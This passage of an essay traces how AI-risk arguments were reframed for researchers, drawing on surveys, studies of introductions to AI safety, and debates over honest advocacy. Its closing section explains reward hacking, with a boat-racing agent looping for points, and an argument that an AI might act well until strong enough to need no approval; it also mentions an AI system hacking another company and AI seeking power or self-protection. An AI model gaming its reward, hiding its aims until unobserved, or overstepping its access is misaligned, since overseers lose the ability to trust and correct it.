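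Better wording in the survey can't explain the rise, since the argument stayed the same. ChatGPT can't explain it either, because it came out at the end of November 2022, almost four months after the survey closed. Either researchers had changed their minds, or the population surveyed had changed as the two conferences grew to several times as many authors by 2021 as in 2015.

Researchers' forecasts of human-level AI also hardly changed between 2016 and late 2019, when they gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022). A strong majority already wanted more safety research in 2019, although AI Impacts warns that many of that year's questions were worded differently. Much of the shift toward supporting safety research may therefore have happened within about three years of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

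Between the summer of 2022 and the fall of 2023, researchers' expected date for powerful AI moved 13 years closer, but the share who considered Russell's problem very important fell from 58% to 54%. If researchers had become concerned mainly because they thought powerful AI was near, that share should have gone up.

### What the researchers accepted

The surveys suggest that researchers came to accept AI safety as a subject without becoming more afraid of a catastrophe. The questionnaire defined "AI safety research" broadly, to include work on long-term existential risk, on making machine learning easier to interpret, on proving programs correct and on policies that would spread AI's benefits. A researcher could therefore want more of it without sharing Bostrom's views on AI.

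AI researchers also doubted parts of the original argument. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked them how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. The median respondent gave less than even odds to only one trait, taking actions to gain power, which is close to the argument's step about convergent instrumental goals. In the same survey, 86% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about false information, and 55% thought that people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

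Researchers were less dismissive of the intelligence explosion than advocates might have feared when they reworded their texts. In all three rounds of the survey, the median respondent gave a 41–60% chance that an argument for it was broadly correct. But the survey described a milder event than Yudkowsky had in mind. In the survey's version, AI research speeds itself up until, in less than five years, technological progress is more than ten times faster. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at everything within two years of overtaking them.

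Researchers' willingness to work on the problem grew more slowly than their agreement that it mattered. The share who thought Russell's problem more valuable to work on than other problems in AI rose from 8% in 2016 to 27% in 2022, but 40% still thought it less valuable. Some of them may have thought it was too early to make progress, since 57% said it was harder than other problems.

AI Impacts' fourth survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, showed a clearer rise in fear. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment had doubled from 5% to 10% since 2023, while the mean rose only from about 16% to 18%. The year by which respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task had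 moved from 2047 to 2042.

A smaller poll from October 2026 suggests that even the idea of an intelligence explosion is fairly respectable among researchers. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, on a Romanian technology site, describes answers that 103 researchers gave to Cybernews. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that an AI able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few respondents, the poll is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

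### How far to trust the surveys

Most people invited to these surveys did not reply, and those who did may be more interested in the subject. In 2016, Grace and colleagues compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents. The respondents had fewer years in the field on average (8.6 against 11.1) and fewer citations (about 2,700 against 4,500). The team considered these differences small, but if senior researchers are more skeptical, the surveys overstate concern. By the 2024 round, the response rate had fallen to 10%.

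Thomas Dietterich, a well-known researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference, was among about 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he read the questions and declined because he thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and promoted the idea of an existential threat. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace answers that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

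Dietterich's objection is strongest against the probability estimates. In a related experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the wording. The objection is weaker against the rise in concern about Russell's problem, because a leading question should bias answers about equally in each round if its wording stays the same.

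Researchers who know more about AI safety tend to be more worried. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), based on a survey of 111 AI experts, reports that those least familiar with the field's basic concepts were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments might persuade people who encounter them, in which case it would be worth preventing an off-putting name from keeping researchers away. Or people who find the idea of an AI catastrophe silly might not read about it.

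### Which introductions researchers preferred

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns ran the most direct test of how to present AI risk to researchers. They recruited about 28 people, chosen at random from authors at three leading machine-learning conferences, and gave them eight short introductions to AI safety. Participants rated each one from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

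From best to worst, the combined ranking was:

1. Jacob Steinhardt's blog series on how AI systems change in kind as they grow
2. Gates's own talk about what AI researchers think of the risk
3. an article by Sam Bowman, a professor who worked on language models
4. a post by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI
5. a 2014 essay by Russell
6. a talk by Paul Christiano
7. an essay by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy
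8. a talk by Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy

Gates and Burns concluded that researchers preferred technical material by machine-learning researchers, and that texts popular among effective altruists might not work well for this audience. In written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on existential risk. Eight years earlier, Steinhardt had recommended to Muehlhauser almost exactly what these participants preferred. His own series ranked first in the study.

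Gates and Burns included nothing by Yudkowsky or MIRI. Of the writers they included, Cotra and Carlsmith were closest to the rationalist community's style, and both did worse than Steinhardt, Bowman and Russell, who had university posts. Christiano, who came sixth, is harder to classify because he was a machine-learning researcher who had also worked with MIRI.

The sample was also too small to settle most of the ranking. In the discussion under *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, a reader calculated that participants' average rating for how much they liked each item was 5.7 out of 7 for Steinhardt's series and 5.4 for Gates's talk. If people liked the two equally, a difference at least that large would still occur about 29% of the time. Participants also read everything in the same order, so they had already read Russell, Bowman and Steinhardt before they reached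 Carlsmith.

Participants could see the authors' names, so they might have been responding to reputation. One commenter proposed repeating the study with the names swapped. Gates agreed that status was probably important, but doubted they would have the time, money and access to researchers to test it. Gates came second despite not being an AI researcher, which is some evidence that reputation wasn't the only factor.

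Gates's talk also complicates the case for leaving out existential risk. A commenter on the LessWrong version said the talk was about alignment and existential risk throughout. Steinhardt's series made no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mentioned alignment. The commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on as before, but would at least learn from Gates's talk that alignment was a real field of research.

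Gates and Burns hadn't asked how much each introduction changed people's minds, which several readers thought was the question that mattered. One suspected that researchers objected to the content rather than the presentation, since they seemed to like arguments for AI safety that left out its main concerns. Another thought Gates and Burns had assumed that the arguments were right and only needed better framing, when knowledgeable researchers might have good reasons to disagree. The study is some evidence that researchers prefer a technical, less alarming introduction, but not that such an introduction makes them more worried.

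### Academics judge MIRI's work

In 2016, three years after MIRI changed its name, Open Philanthropy arranged for academics to judge its mathematics. MIRI chose five of its best recent papers and results. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, reviewed most of them, as did four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers: Christiano, Steinhardt, Dario Amodei and Christopher Olah.

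Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its reviewer thought only a limited number of computer scientists could have produced. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

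Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

These reviewers read the papers and most were unimpressed, which counts against the hope that researchers would be impressed once they got past the word "Singularity". But MIRI had predicted that, whether or not the research was going well, the reviewers would be unimpressed without more discussion than they had time for. In its response, MIRI (2016) called the criticisms generally reasonable and said its own explanations might be weak. The review also left out a paper that MIRI had written for academic readers. Two of the advisers, Steinhardt and Amodei, had been criticizing MIRI's approach since 2013, while Christiano, who had thought about these problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

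Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's "idiosyncratic and undiplomatic" way of communicating had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem. It thought some were reluctant to do technical research on AI risk because they did not want to be associated with MIRI. These were a funder's impressions, given without names or numbers, but Open Philanthropy knew both sides and wanted the field to grow. If it was right, association with MIRI still discouraged some researchers from working on AI risk in 2016, despite the institute's new name.

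Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with writing about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others were paying attention. It announced another $3.75 million over three years in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017). The grants are poor evidence of academic acceptance because Open Philanthropy already considered AI risk an outstanding cause and had reasons to support MIRI that a computer science department would not share.

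### What safety experts and academics remember

Between March 2023 and February 2024, seventeen AI safety experts gave their views on the movement's mistakes in interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, a project published by the research organization FAR.AI. Nine said the movement relied too much on abstract theory, especially Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Eight thought it was too insular, and two of them mentioned the rationalists' jargon and science-fiction language. Six criticized its messaging, including four who thought some people pushed extreme or weird views.

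The most common complaint was about how advocates argued, and it applied to an Oxford professor's book as well as to blog posts. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended MIRI against this complaint by saying that when MIRI did much of its theoretical work, there were no highly capable general-purpose models to run experiments on.

David Krueger, an AI professor, didn't want softer language. He thought advocates were too scared to say things like "AI might take over", which he considered a clear way to get attention. Everyone interviewed already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews contain criticism from within the movement and don't show what skeptical professors thought.

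In Transformer's 2025 report *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had written off alignment, and the people worried about existential risk, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models work, compared the academics' suspicion to how you feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She also said that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in computer science.

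This is hard to reconcile with the surveys, in which most researchers wanted more safety research by 2022. Saphra and Krueger may have been talking about a different group, such as established professors. But researchers could also think the problem is important and still distrust the people best known for talking about it. In that case, distancing AI risk from the rationalist community could lead researchers to take the risk more seriously without changing the community's reputation.

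### Other explanations

The effect of distancing is hard to isolate. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the Singularity Institute had kept its name, Bostrom had published on a blog and Russell had written about Friendly AI. No separate group of machine-learning researchers heard only the old version of the argument. The steps also came close together, between the renaming in 2013 and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, while several other things were changing.

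The most obvious alternative explanation is progress in AI itself. Neural networks improved rapidly from 2012, and in 2016, 67% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed said that progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. A researcher who saw this might have become concerned without reading anything about AI risk. In the simplest version of this explanation, researchers worried more because they expected human-level AI sooner, but their forecasts were stable between 2016 and 2022, which is evidence against it. Progress could still have persuaded them by producing systems that visibly did what their designers had asked for instead of what the designers wanted.

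Famous supporters and new money arrived in 2015. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* records that grants funded by Elon Musk drew nearly 300 applicants and went to 37 projects, including ones at Berkeley and Oxford. In its *2016 Annual Report* (2017), the Future of Life Institute counted more than 40 academic publications by its grantees and credited its open letters with helping make AI safety a mainstream research topic. The institute had an interest in believing this, but researchers do respond to grants, and a professor with a grant for AI safety makes the subject look normal to students and colleagues.

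These explanations overlap with distancing. Many of the letter's signatories would probably have refused to sign one about Friendly AI and the Singularity, and some professors might not have applied for money from the Singularity Institute. If so, distancing mattered because the money and the famous names would have had less influence on researchers without it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* changed the vocabulary and the venue but kept all four steps of the argument, including the intelligence explosion. The more of the change in researchers' attitudes the book explains, the more reason there is to think it helped to have a professor publish the argument with a university press, and the less reason there is to think it helped to drop the intelligence explosion.

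The old circle also kept recruiting. Many prominent alignment researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field, according to Transformer. Web forums, career advice and prize competitions helped send more people into companies and universities. Applications to one training program for alignment researchers rose roughly twentyfold in three years. Some of the concern found in surveys may therefore have come from younger researchers who had arrived through LessWrong, rather than from older ones persuaded by the new presentation.

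The timing is most consistent with distancing having made the subject more respectable. Between 2016 and 2022, as researchers could increasingly read about AI safety in ordinary technical papers, more of them came to think it important and wanted more research, but their median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe stayed the same. One would expect roughly this result from papers that gave researchers problems to solve and said little about extinction. New grants would have had much the same effect, though, so the timing can't distinguish between the two explanations.

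Distancing explains greater fear much less well. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment doubled only between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. By then, advocates had become blunter. In May 2023, many leading AI scientists had signed a statement that put "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* AI had also improved a great deal, which is probably the larger reason.

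Differences between audiences suggest that new authors and new research problems did more than a new name to make AI researchers take the risk seriously. MIRI took a neutral name but kept its theoretical research and its manner, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy still thought that MIRI put researchers off. The machine-learning researchers who rated introductions to AI risk for Gates and Burns knew nothing about any renaming, and they preferred technical texts by people in their own field. They gave the lowest ratings to the texts by Cotra and Carlsmith, which effective altruists had recommended to one another.

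## Was the distancing honest?

The advocates who distanced AI risk from its origins rarely seem to have said anything false. People still disagree about whether they were honest, partly because both sides use "lying" for at least four different acts:

- Stating a falsehood: a speaker asserts something that they believe is untrue.
- Hiding a motive: a speaker gives a true reason for a request or decision and keeps back the one that matters most to them.
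- Leaving out a source or affiliation: a speaker presents an idea without telling the audience where it came from or which group the speaker belongs to.
- Choosing premises the audience accepts: a speaker with several reasons for a conclusion argues from the one that the listeners already find plausible.

Stating a falsehood is dishonest. Choosing which premises to argue from, as a good teacher does, is honest as long as the speaker believes them and doesn't pretend to have no other reasons. Hiding a motive or an affiliation is harder to judge. It matters whether the listener would have decided differently had they known, and whether the speaker would have told anyone who asked.

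### The name, the safety paper and the reading list

The Singularity Institute concealed very little when it changed its name. As it announced, it had promised Singularity University that it would make the change. It did not announce that it also wanted to escape Ray Kurzweil's reputation, but Muehlhauser had explained this on a public forum seven months earlier. An AI professor who read only the announcement would have missed this second motive, but it is hard to think of a decision that knowing it would have changed.

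The announcement was less candid about the institute's original aim. But in early 2024 MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote openly that the institute had begun by trying to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper about cleaning robots, does not discuss extinction. But Amodei and his colleagues told readers that they were leaving superintelligence aside, and they cited work that made the more alarming case. Steinhardt and Amodei doubted parts of that case. A co-author who did fear extinction would have left out a motive for the work, but readers of a technical paper mostly want to know whether a method works, and they can check that without knowing the motive behind it.

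The motive matters more when someone uses a text for a different purpose. There was nothing wrong with wording the open letter of January 2015 so that people could sign it without believing in an intelligence explosion. But anyone who later counted those signatures as support for Bostrom's whole argument would mislead people.

The reading list is a smaller case and harder to judge. An outreach worker who talked to AI researchers about safety used to email them a reading list. The worker very rarely included its "Rationalist" section, and only after raising the subject in person and getting a positive reaction. In a LessWrong discussion, the worker explained that the field needed a place for people who wanted to work in universities or companies, away from the rationalist community, and that people who would like that community usually found it themselves once they started searching the web.

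A commenter asked whether the worker feared that mentioning LessWrong would put researchers off. If so, the commenter thought, LessWrong had a bad reputation that its members should try to fix. The commenter also thought that not mentioning LessWrong might have the benefit of keeping the community from being "diluted". The commenter admitted wanting to flinch away from the whole subject.

The worker told nobody anything false, and the researchers knew that the readings were about AI safety. The problem is the rule for deciding whom to tell, because a researcher who dislikes the rationalists has the most reason to want to know about the connection and is the least likely to hear about it. This hardly matters to someone choosing an article to read, but it matters more to someone about to change careers, because some of their future colleagues and funders will come from that community. In the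 worker's favor, the connection was easy to find, and the worker described the practice openly to strangers.

### Honesty and recruitment

In January 2017 the blogger Sarah Constantin (2017), in *EA Has A Lying Problem*, accused prominent effective altruists of defending dishonesty for the greater good. Her evidence was a handful of online comments:

- Benjamin Todd, who ran the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, had suggested that critics show their posts to an organization before publishing them.
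- Robert Wiblin, also of 80,000 Hours, had compared a pledge to give away 10% of one's income for life to a marriage vow, which people sometimes break when keeping it would do too much harm.
- Jacy Reese, an animal advocate, had counted intuition as evidence that leaflets persuade people to eat less meat. In one study, only one of 486 students who were shown a leaflet became vegetarian, and in a controlled study the leaflets made no difference.

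None of this was about AI, and Constantin soon retracted some of it. In *Response to Criticism* (2017) she wrote that none of the comments she had quoted were lies, that she had exaggerated for effect, and that she had been wrong to suggest that Todd was pursuing a nefarious strategy. She stood by her criticism of Wiblin. She also wrote that some readers had defended deception in a good cause, which she took as a sign that the attitude was not limited to a few people.

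The one remark about AI in the exchange counts against her charge. Todd told her that 80,000 Hours stated what it really thought in its career guide, even where this could make it look bad, and gave as an example its belief that risks from AI are important. So at least one organization with a large student audience was publicizing the belief that others were keeping quiet about.

Other effective altruists were divided. *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, a reply on the EA Forum, roughly agrees with her main points but criticizes her essay for lacking the cooperative spirit it recommends. Another forum member pointed out that people in the movement had challenged each of her examples at the time, as one would hope in an honest community.

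Her general argument is better than her examples. She wrote that the case for lying on behalf of a good movement would work equally well for a movement that only claimed to do good. She compared the result to a financial bubble, in which everyone looks at the current price without checking what the asset is worth.

The same thing could happen to AI safety without anyone lying. Suppose advocates always use whichever argument recruits the most researchers. The field grows, and newcomers take its size as a sign that the danger is real. But if the researchers joined because of, say, unreliable software, their number isn't evidence about whether an intelligence explosion is likely. To prevent this, somebody has to keep stating the original reasons where critics can attack them.

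### Is it lying to leave out what you believe?

By 2023 the argument had moved from research to policy. That October, Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had been talking to AI safety researchers, investors and politicians about halting work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Too many people had told them that a halt would be ideal but was not feasible, and that anyone who asked for one would lose influence over the measures that were feasible. These people therefore chose their words tactically, while taking care never to say anything outright false.

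Leahy and Alfour called this lying. By their definition, hiding your beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever your intentions.

Their main example was the "responsible scaling policy", in which an AI company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. They wrote that many safety advocates praised these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that a saner world would stop all progress toward AGI. They said this was why people had often told them that they were in the minority even within the AI safety community. They especially criticized Paul Christiano, whose group ARC had described its proposal as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing.

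Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence because it came from private conversations with people Leahy and Alfour did not name. Silence is also hard to interpret. Christiano might have been hiding a wish to stop AI, or he might have thought scaling policies were the better idea.

The most popular reply on the EA Forum objected to the word "lie". The commenter wrote that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it has a better chance of passing, and that this is not remotely dishonest unless they misrepresent their preference elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an advocate who calls a scaling policy the best measure available is choosing which premises to argue from, but one who privately thinks the policy will fail and tells a senator that it makes further scaling safe is stating a falsehood. Leahy and Alfour's definition of lying also covers an advocate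 who merely lets the senator get that impression.

Alfour returned to the subject in *On Lies and Liars*, where he complained about readers who had told him that omissions are not lies. One had pointed out that witnesses swear to tell "the whole truth" as well as the truth, which would be unnecessary if omissions already counted as lies. The reader has a point about what "lie" means, but the oath does little to excuse omissions. Courts added the phrase because a witness can deceive a jury by leaving things out.

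Keeping quiet about one's views can harm other people, whether or not it counts as lying. If nine of ten experts who privately favor a halt publicly ask only for reporting rules, a politician will see the tenth, who openly asks for a halt, as an extremist. A policy worker quoted in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy* agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for others to be honest. But she thought "lying" and "cowardice" were the wrong terms, and she had become more sympathetic to those who work with government since moving to Washington.

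Something similar happened earlier with AI researchers. When Amodei and colleagues wrote that talking about superintelligence could lead to needless speculation, they made it a little harder for the next researcher to bring up the subject. At least some of them meant what they wrote, so this was not deception. But their paper would have had the same effect on MIRI's standing even if all six had secretly agreed with Yudkowsky.

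### The case for the defense

The simplest defense is that many of the speakers did not believe what the critics say they hid, so their moderate statements accurately reflected their views. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander describes most people in AI safety, himself included, as uncertain and looking for the least bad incremental steps. They put the chance of a catastrophe at perhaps 5, 15 or 30 percent, while MIRI seems to put it at around 95 to 99. Alexander thinks that both camps sincerely hold their positions, and that each also believes its own message is better publicity.

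This defense works for Steinhardt and for Alexander's moderates. It would not have worked for Muehlhauser's draft on "trustworthy autonomous programs", had he published it, because he did believe in self-improving superintelligence. Someone in his position would have to argue instead that the problems he described were real and worth solving anyway. Even Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a critic of this approach, accepts that job losses and bioterrorism are serious issues. But in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the online supplement to his 2025 book, he objects that solving them would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

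*Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* observes that even people who only say true things choose truths that make them look good over their most embarrassing secrets. If selecting what to say were dishonest in itself, nobody would be honest. But this also makes "I never said anything false" a low standard, and the tactical advocates whom Leahy and Alfour describe claimed little more than that.

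MIRI has a stronger claim to honesty because it published its strategy conversations from 2013 and 2014, in which its leaders discussed which arguments and problems would appeal to academics. An organization that wanted to trick professors would be unlikely to have put its reasoning on its own website, and publication shows that MIRI was willing for academics to know what it was doing. Still, MIRI had edited the transcripts, and publishing them was not the same as telling academics. The most likely readers were MIRI's supporters. A logician invited to a workshop could have found the transcripts but had no particular reason to look.

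### MIRI turns to blunt language

MIRI stopped seeking respectability after disappointing research results. In December 2020, Soares wrote that the research program MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky announced that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus 2025) calls the announcement ostensibly an April Fool's joke. In March 2023, Yudkowsky published an article in *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and it was the magazine's most visited page for a week.

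In early 2024, Bourgon made it official that MIRI would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and that its main aim would be an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Until then, he wrote, it had mostly done technical research and spoken to technical audiences. He said MIRI was changing because it had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken the warnings more seriously in 2023 than it had expected.

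MIRI was open about beliefs that a more cautious organization would have kept to itself. Yudkowsky and Soares thought that people as they are now should not try to align a superintelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, for instance by uploading minds to computers, and leave the problem to the resulting, smarter "(trans)humans". MIRI included this transhumanist hope in its official strategy eleven years after it gave up the name "Singularity Institute".

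Not everyone at MIRI agreed with the new direction, and the 2013 disagreement about whom to address continued. One dissenting researcher wanted MIRI to concentrate on technical arguments for government scientists and decision-makers at AI companies, and to build an academic consensus about the risks.

Late in 2024 a member of MIRI's communications team explained how the team now tried to write. It would speak up even if this made it seem less respectable, and avoid euphemisms and "needlessly academic stylings". It would not use arguments it considered weak, or ask for more or less than it thought necessary as a bargaining tactic. If it called for a halt lasting decades, it meant one. These rules forbid hiding a motive as well as stating a falsehood.

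The writer admitted that MIRI had published disappointingly little in the previous six months. When the team wrote engagingly, it worried that readers would take the writing for marketing and look for hidden motives.

One reader objected that "if we build it we all die" overstated what anyone knows, and thought MIRI would be more credible if it said that alignment might be very difficult and nobody should go ahead without a sound safety case. MIRI could answer that it was reporting its real opinion. But a candid opinion may still be wrong, and a blunt speaker can mislead an audience about how far experts agree, just as a cautious one can.

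Soares urged others to follow MIRI's example in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He argued that listeners pick up on shame, so people who treat their fear of AI as embarrassing teach others to dismiss it. At one dinner with an elected official, he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a much greater worry was self-improving AI wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

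Soares used "courage" to mean stating one's views plainly, not being rude or overconfident. A speaker could tell a senator what they really feared, add that the senator did not have to agree, and then work with the senator on whatever they had in common. Soares did not object to seeking common ground, as long as the speaker had already named the main worry.

In the comments on *A case for courage*, one of Soares's examples of cowardice was saying that AI deserves attention even if the chance of disaster is very small, when the speaker thinks the chance is substantial. Russell and colleagues had used an argument of this form in 2015, when they compared safety research to home insurance. By Soares's standard, this was cowardly of any of them who thought the chance of disaster was substantial. Another commenter added the practical objection that people hear so many appeals to tiny chances of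 huge harm that they have learned to ignore them, and that some regard them as a trick.

A third commenter agreed about shame but warned against treating a claim as obvious when it is not obvious to the audience. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid, and feel unable to ask for reasons. The commenter had made this mistake in a talk, which led to a critical blog post.

### Had the caution been needless?

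Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on September 16, 2025. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that it became an instant bestseller and was praised by people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. If such a blunt book could succeed, perhaps advocates had never needed to be careful. Some reviewers were unconvinced, though, and Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the argument as "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

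Soares thought the advance praise was solid evidence that people were ready for plain speech. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised the book strongly. One of the others, the retired general Jack Shanahan, wrote that he doubted AI was on course to cause extinction but thought the proposals deserved serious consideration.

Soares also reported that few of the famous people who got an unsolicited email replied, and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, though some of the officials praised the book privately. The people in AI are closest to the audience for whom advocates had softened their language ten years earlier, so the endorsements are weak evidence of whether the softening had been necessary.

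Soares and a friend had already disagreed about a similar case. The friend had helped to write SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. The friend concluded that a milder bill might have passed. Soares thought politicians had mistaken it for ordinary regulation of a young industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask only for annual reports. He conceded that the outcome fitted both views. The endorsements later surprised the friend, who still cautioned that courage might not have worked in 2023 just because it worked in 2025.

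The reservation applies even more to 2013, and there are good signs that attitudes had changed since then. In June 2025, three months before the book came out, members of Congress were already discussing superintelligence at a House hearing. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that one of them, Jill Tokuda, cited a witness's testimony and called it one of the largest existential threats. The official at Soares's dinner had needed no persuading either. Representative Brad Sherman, who held up the book in Congress in January 2026, had been worried about superintelligence since at least 2007.

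Two events outside advocates' control followed in 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. At the beginning of September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning publicly that the leading companies were not acting responsibly. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, linked new demands for information from senators of both parties to both events. Soares, who used to struggle for lawmakers' attention, told *New York* magazine's Intelligencer that about six members of Congress had dropped in on a meeting he had planned with one.

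The clearest case for the book's influence is Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in September 2026 that the book had directly convinced Casar of the danger of extinction, which prepared him to react to the hack and the resignation. On September 3, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence (Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). If Mowshowitz is right, an undiluted version of the argument persuaded a politician before those events did. But his account is second-hand and concerns only one person, and the bill was announced just two days after Coxon's resignation.

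Casar's public statements also show that even a convinced politician adapts the argument. In Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), he says a few Silicon Valley billionaires are racing to build something they admit they cannot control, and he refuses to gamble people's jobs, freedom or lives on it. The Future of Life Institute organized the event, and his message was much more alarming than the institute's 2015 open letter. But he chose premises that voters accept and left out orthogonality and convergent goals.

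Soares has a fair case that some advocates were more cautious than they needed to be with politicians after 2023. But the evidence suggests that caution was needed with AI researchers in the years of the distancing. Open Philanthropy believed in 2016 that MIRI's undiplomatic manner was putting them off, and as late as 2022 the researchers who rated introductions for Gates and Burns disliked an emphasis on existential risk. Bostrom published the full argument in 2014 and got a hearing, but he had the backing of an Oxford institute, which Yudkowsky lacked.

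## What happened to the original arguments?

Researchers now test two ideas from the Singularity Institute's years on commercial AI models. One is that an AI may satisfy the letter of its goal but defeat the purpose. The other is that almost any goal gives a capable AI reasons to protect itself and gain resources. Parts of both ideas were dropped when machine learning researchers adopted them, and papers that use them don't always mention where they came from. The claim that AI would improve itself suddenly won less acceptance, and much of the criticism of it came from people who took AI risk seriously.

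### From smiling faces to reward hacking

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed building machines whose basic emotion was love for humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their values, so that human happiness rewarded them.

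Yudkowsky attacked this in a draft chapter for a book that Bostrom was editing. He asked whether a superintelligence with such values would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard sent his comments to SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded, and copied in the transhumanist and extropian lists. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the example contradictory because it assumed an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one.

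Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer to this natural objection in *Magical Categories* (2008). Suppose an AI learns what a smile is from labeled photographs. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them all into smiles and non-smiles is 2 raised to that number. Any realistic set of photographs fits a vast number of these sortings. Some of them include molecular smiley faces among the smiles and others don't, and the photographs can't rule out either kind because none of them shows a molecular smiley face. Yudkowsky thought more intelligence would not help, because the AI would apply whichever rule it had learned rather than try to guess what Hibbard had in mind.

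He illustrated this with a story that he warned might not be true. In the story, Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it passed their tests on photographs not used in training. It then failed the Pentagon's tests, because all the researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the network had learned to recognize clouds.

Yudkowsky then supposed that the AI had learned exactly Hibbard's idea of a smile. The concept would still make a bad goal. The AI would behave well while it was weak, because it could get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it was powerful enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent grins.

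*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* separated these two failures in 2016. The tank story became the problem of conditions that differ from those in training, and the permanent grin became "reward hacking". Both mechanisms survived, and researchers could now study them separately. The paper left out the galaxy and gave little space to Yudkowsky's most worrying point, that an AI might pass every test until it was strong enough not to need people's approval. It cited his chapter for general concerns about powerful AI, so a reader would not have learned that the chapter contained early versions of two of the paper's five problems. The idea was not exclusively his, though, since economists had long known that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

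Memorable cases helped the name "reward hacking" spread. In December 2016 OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game in which players score points by hitting targets along the course. The boat went round in circles in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

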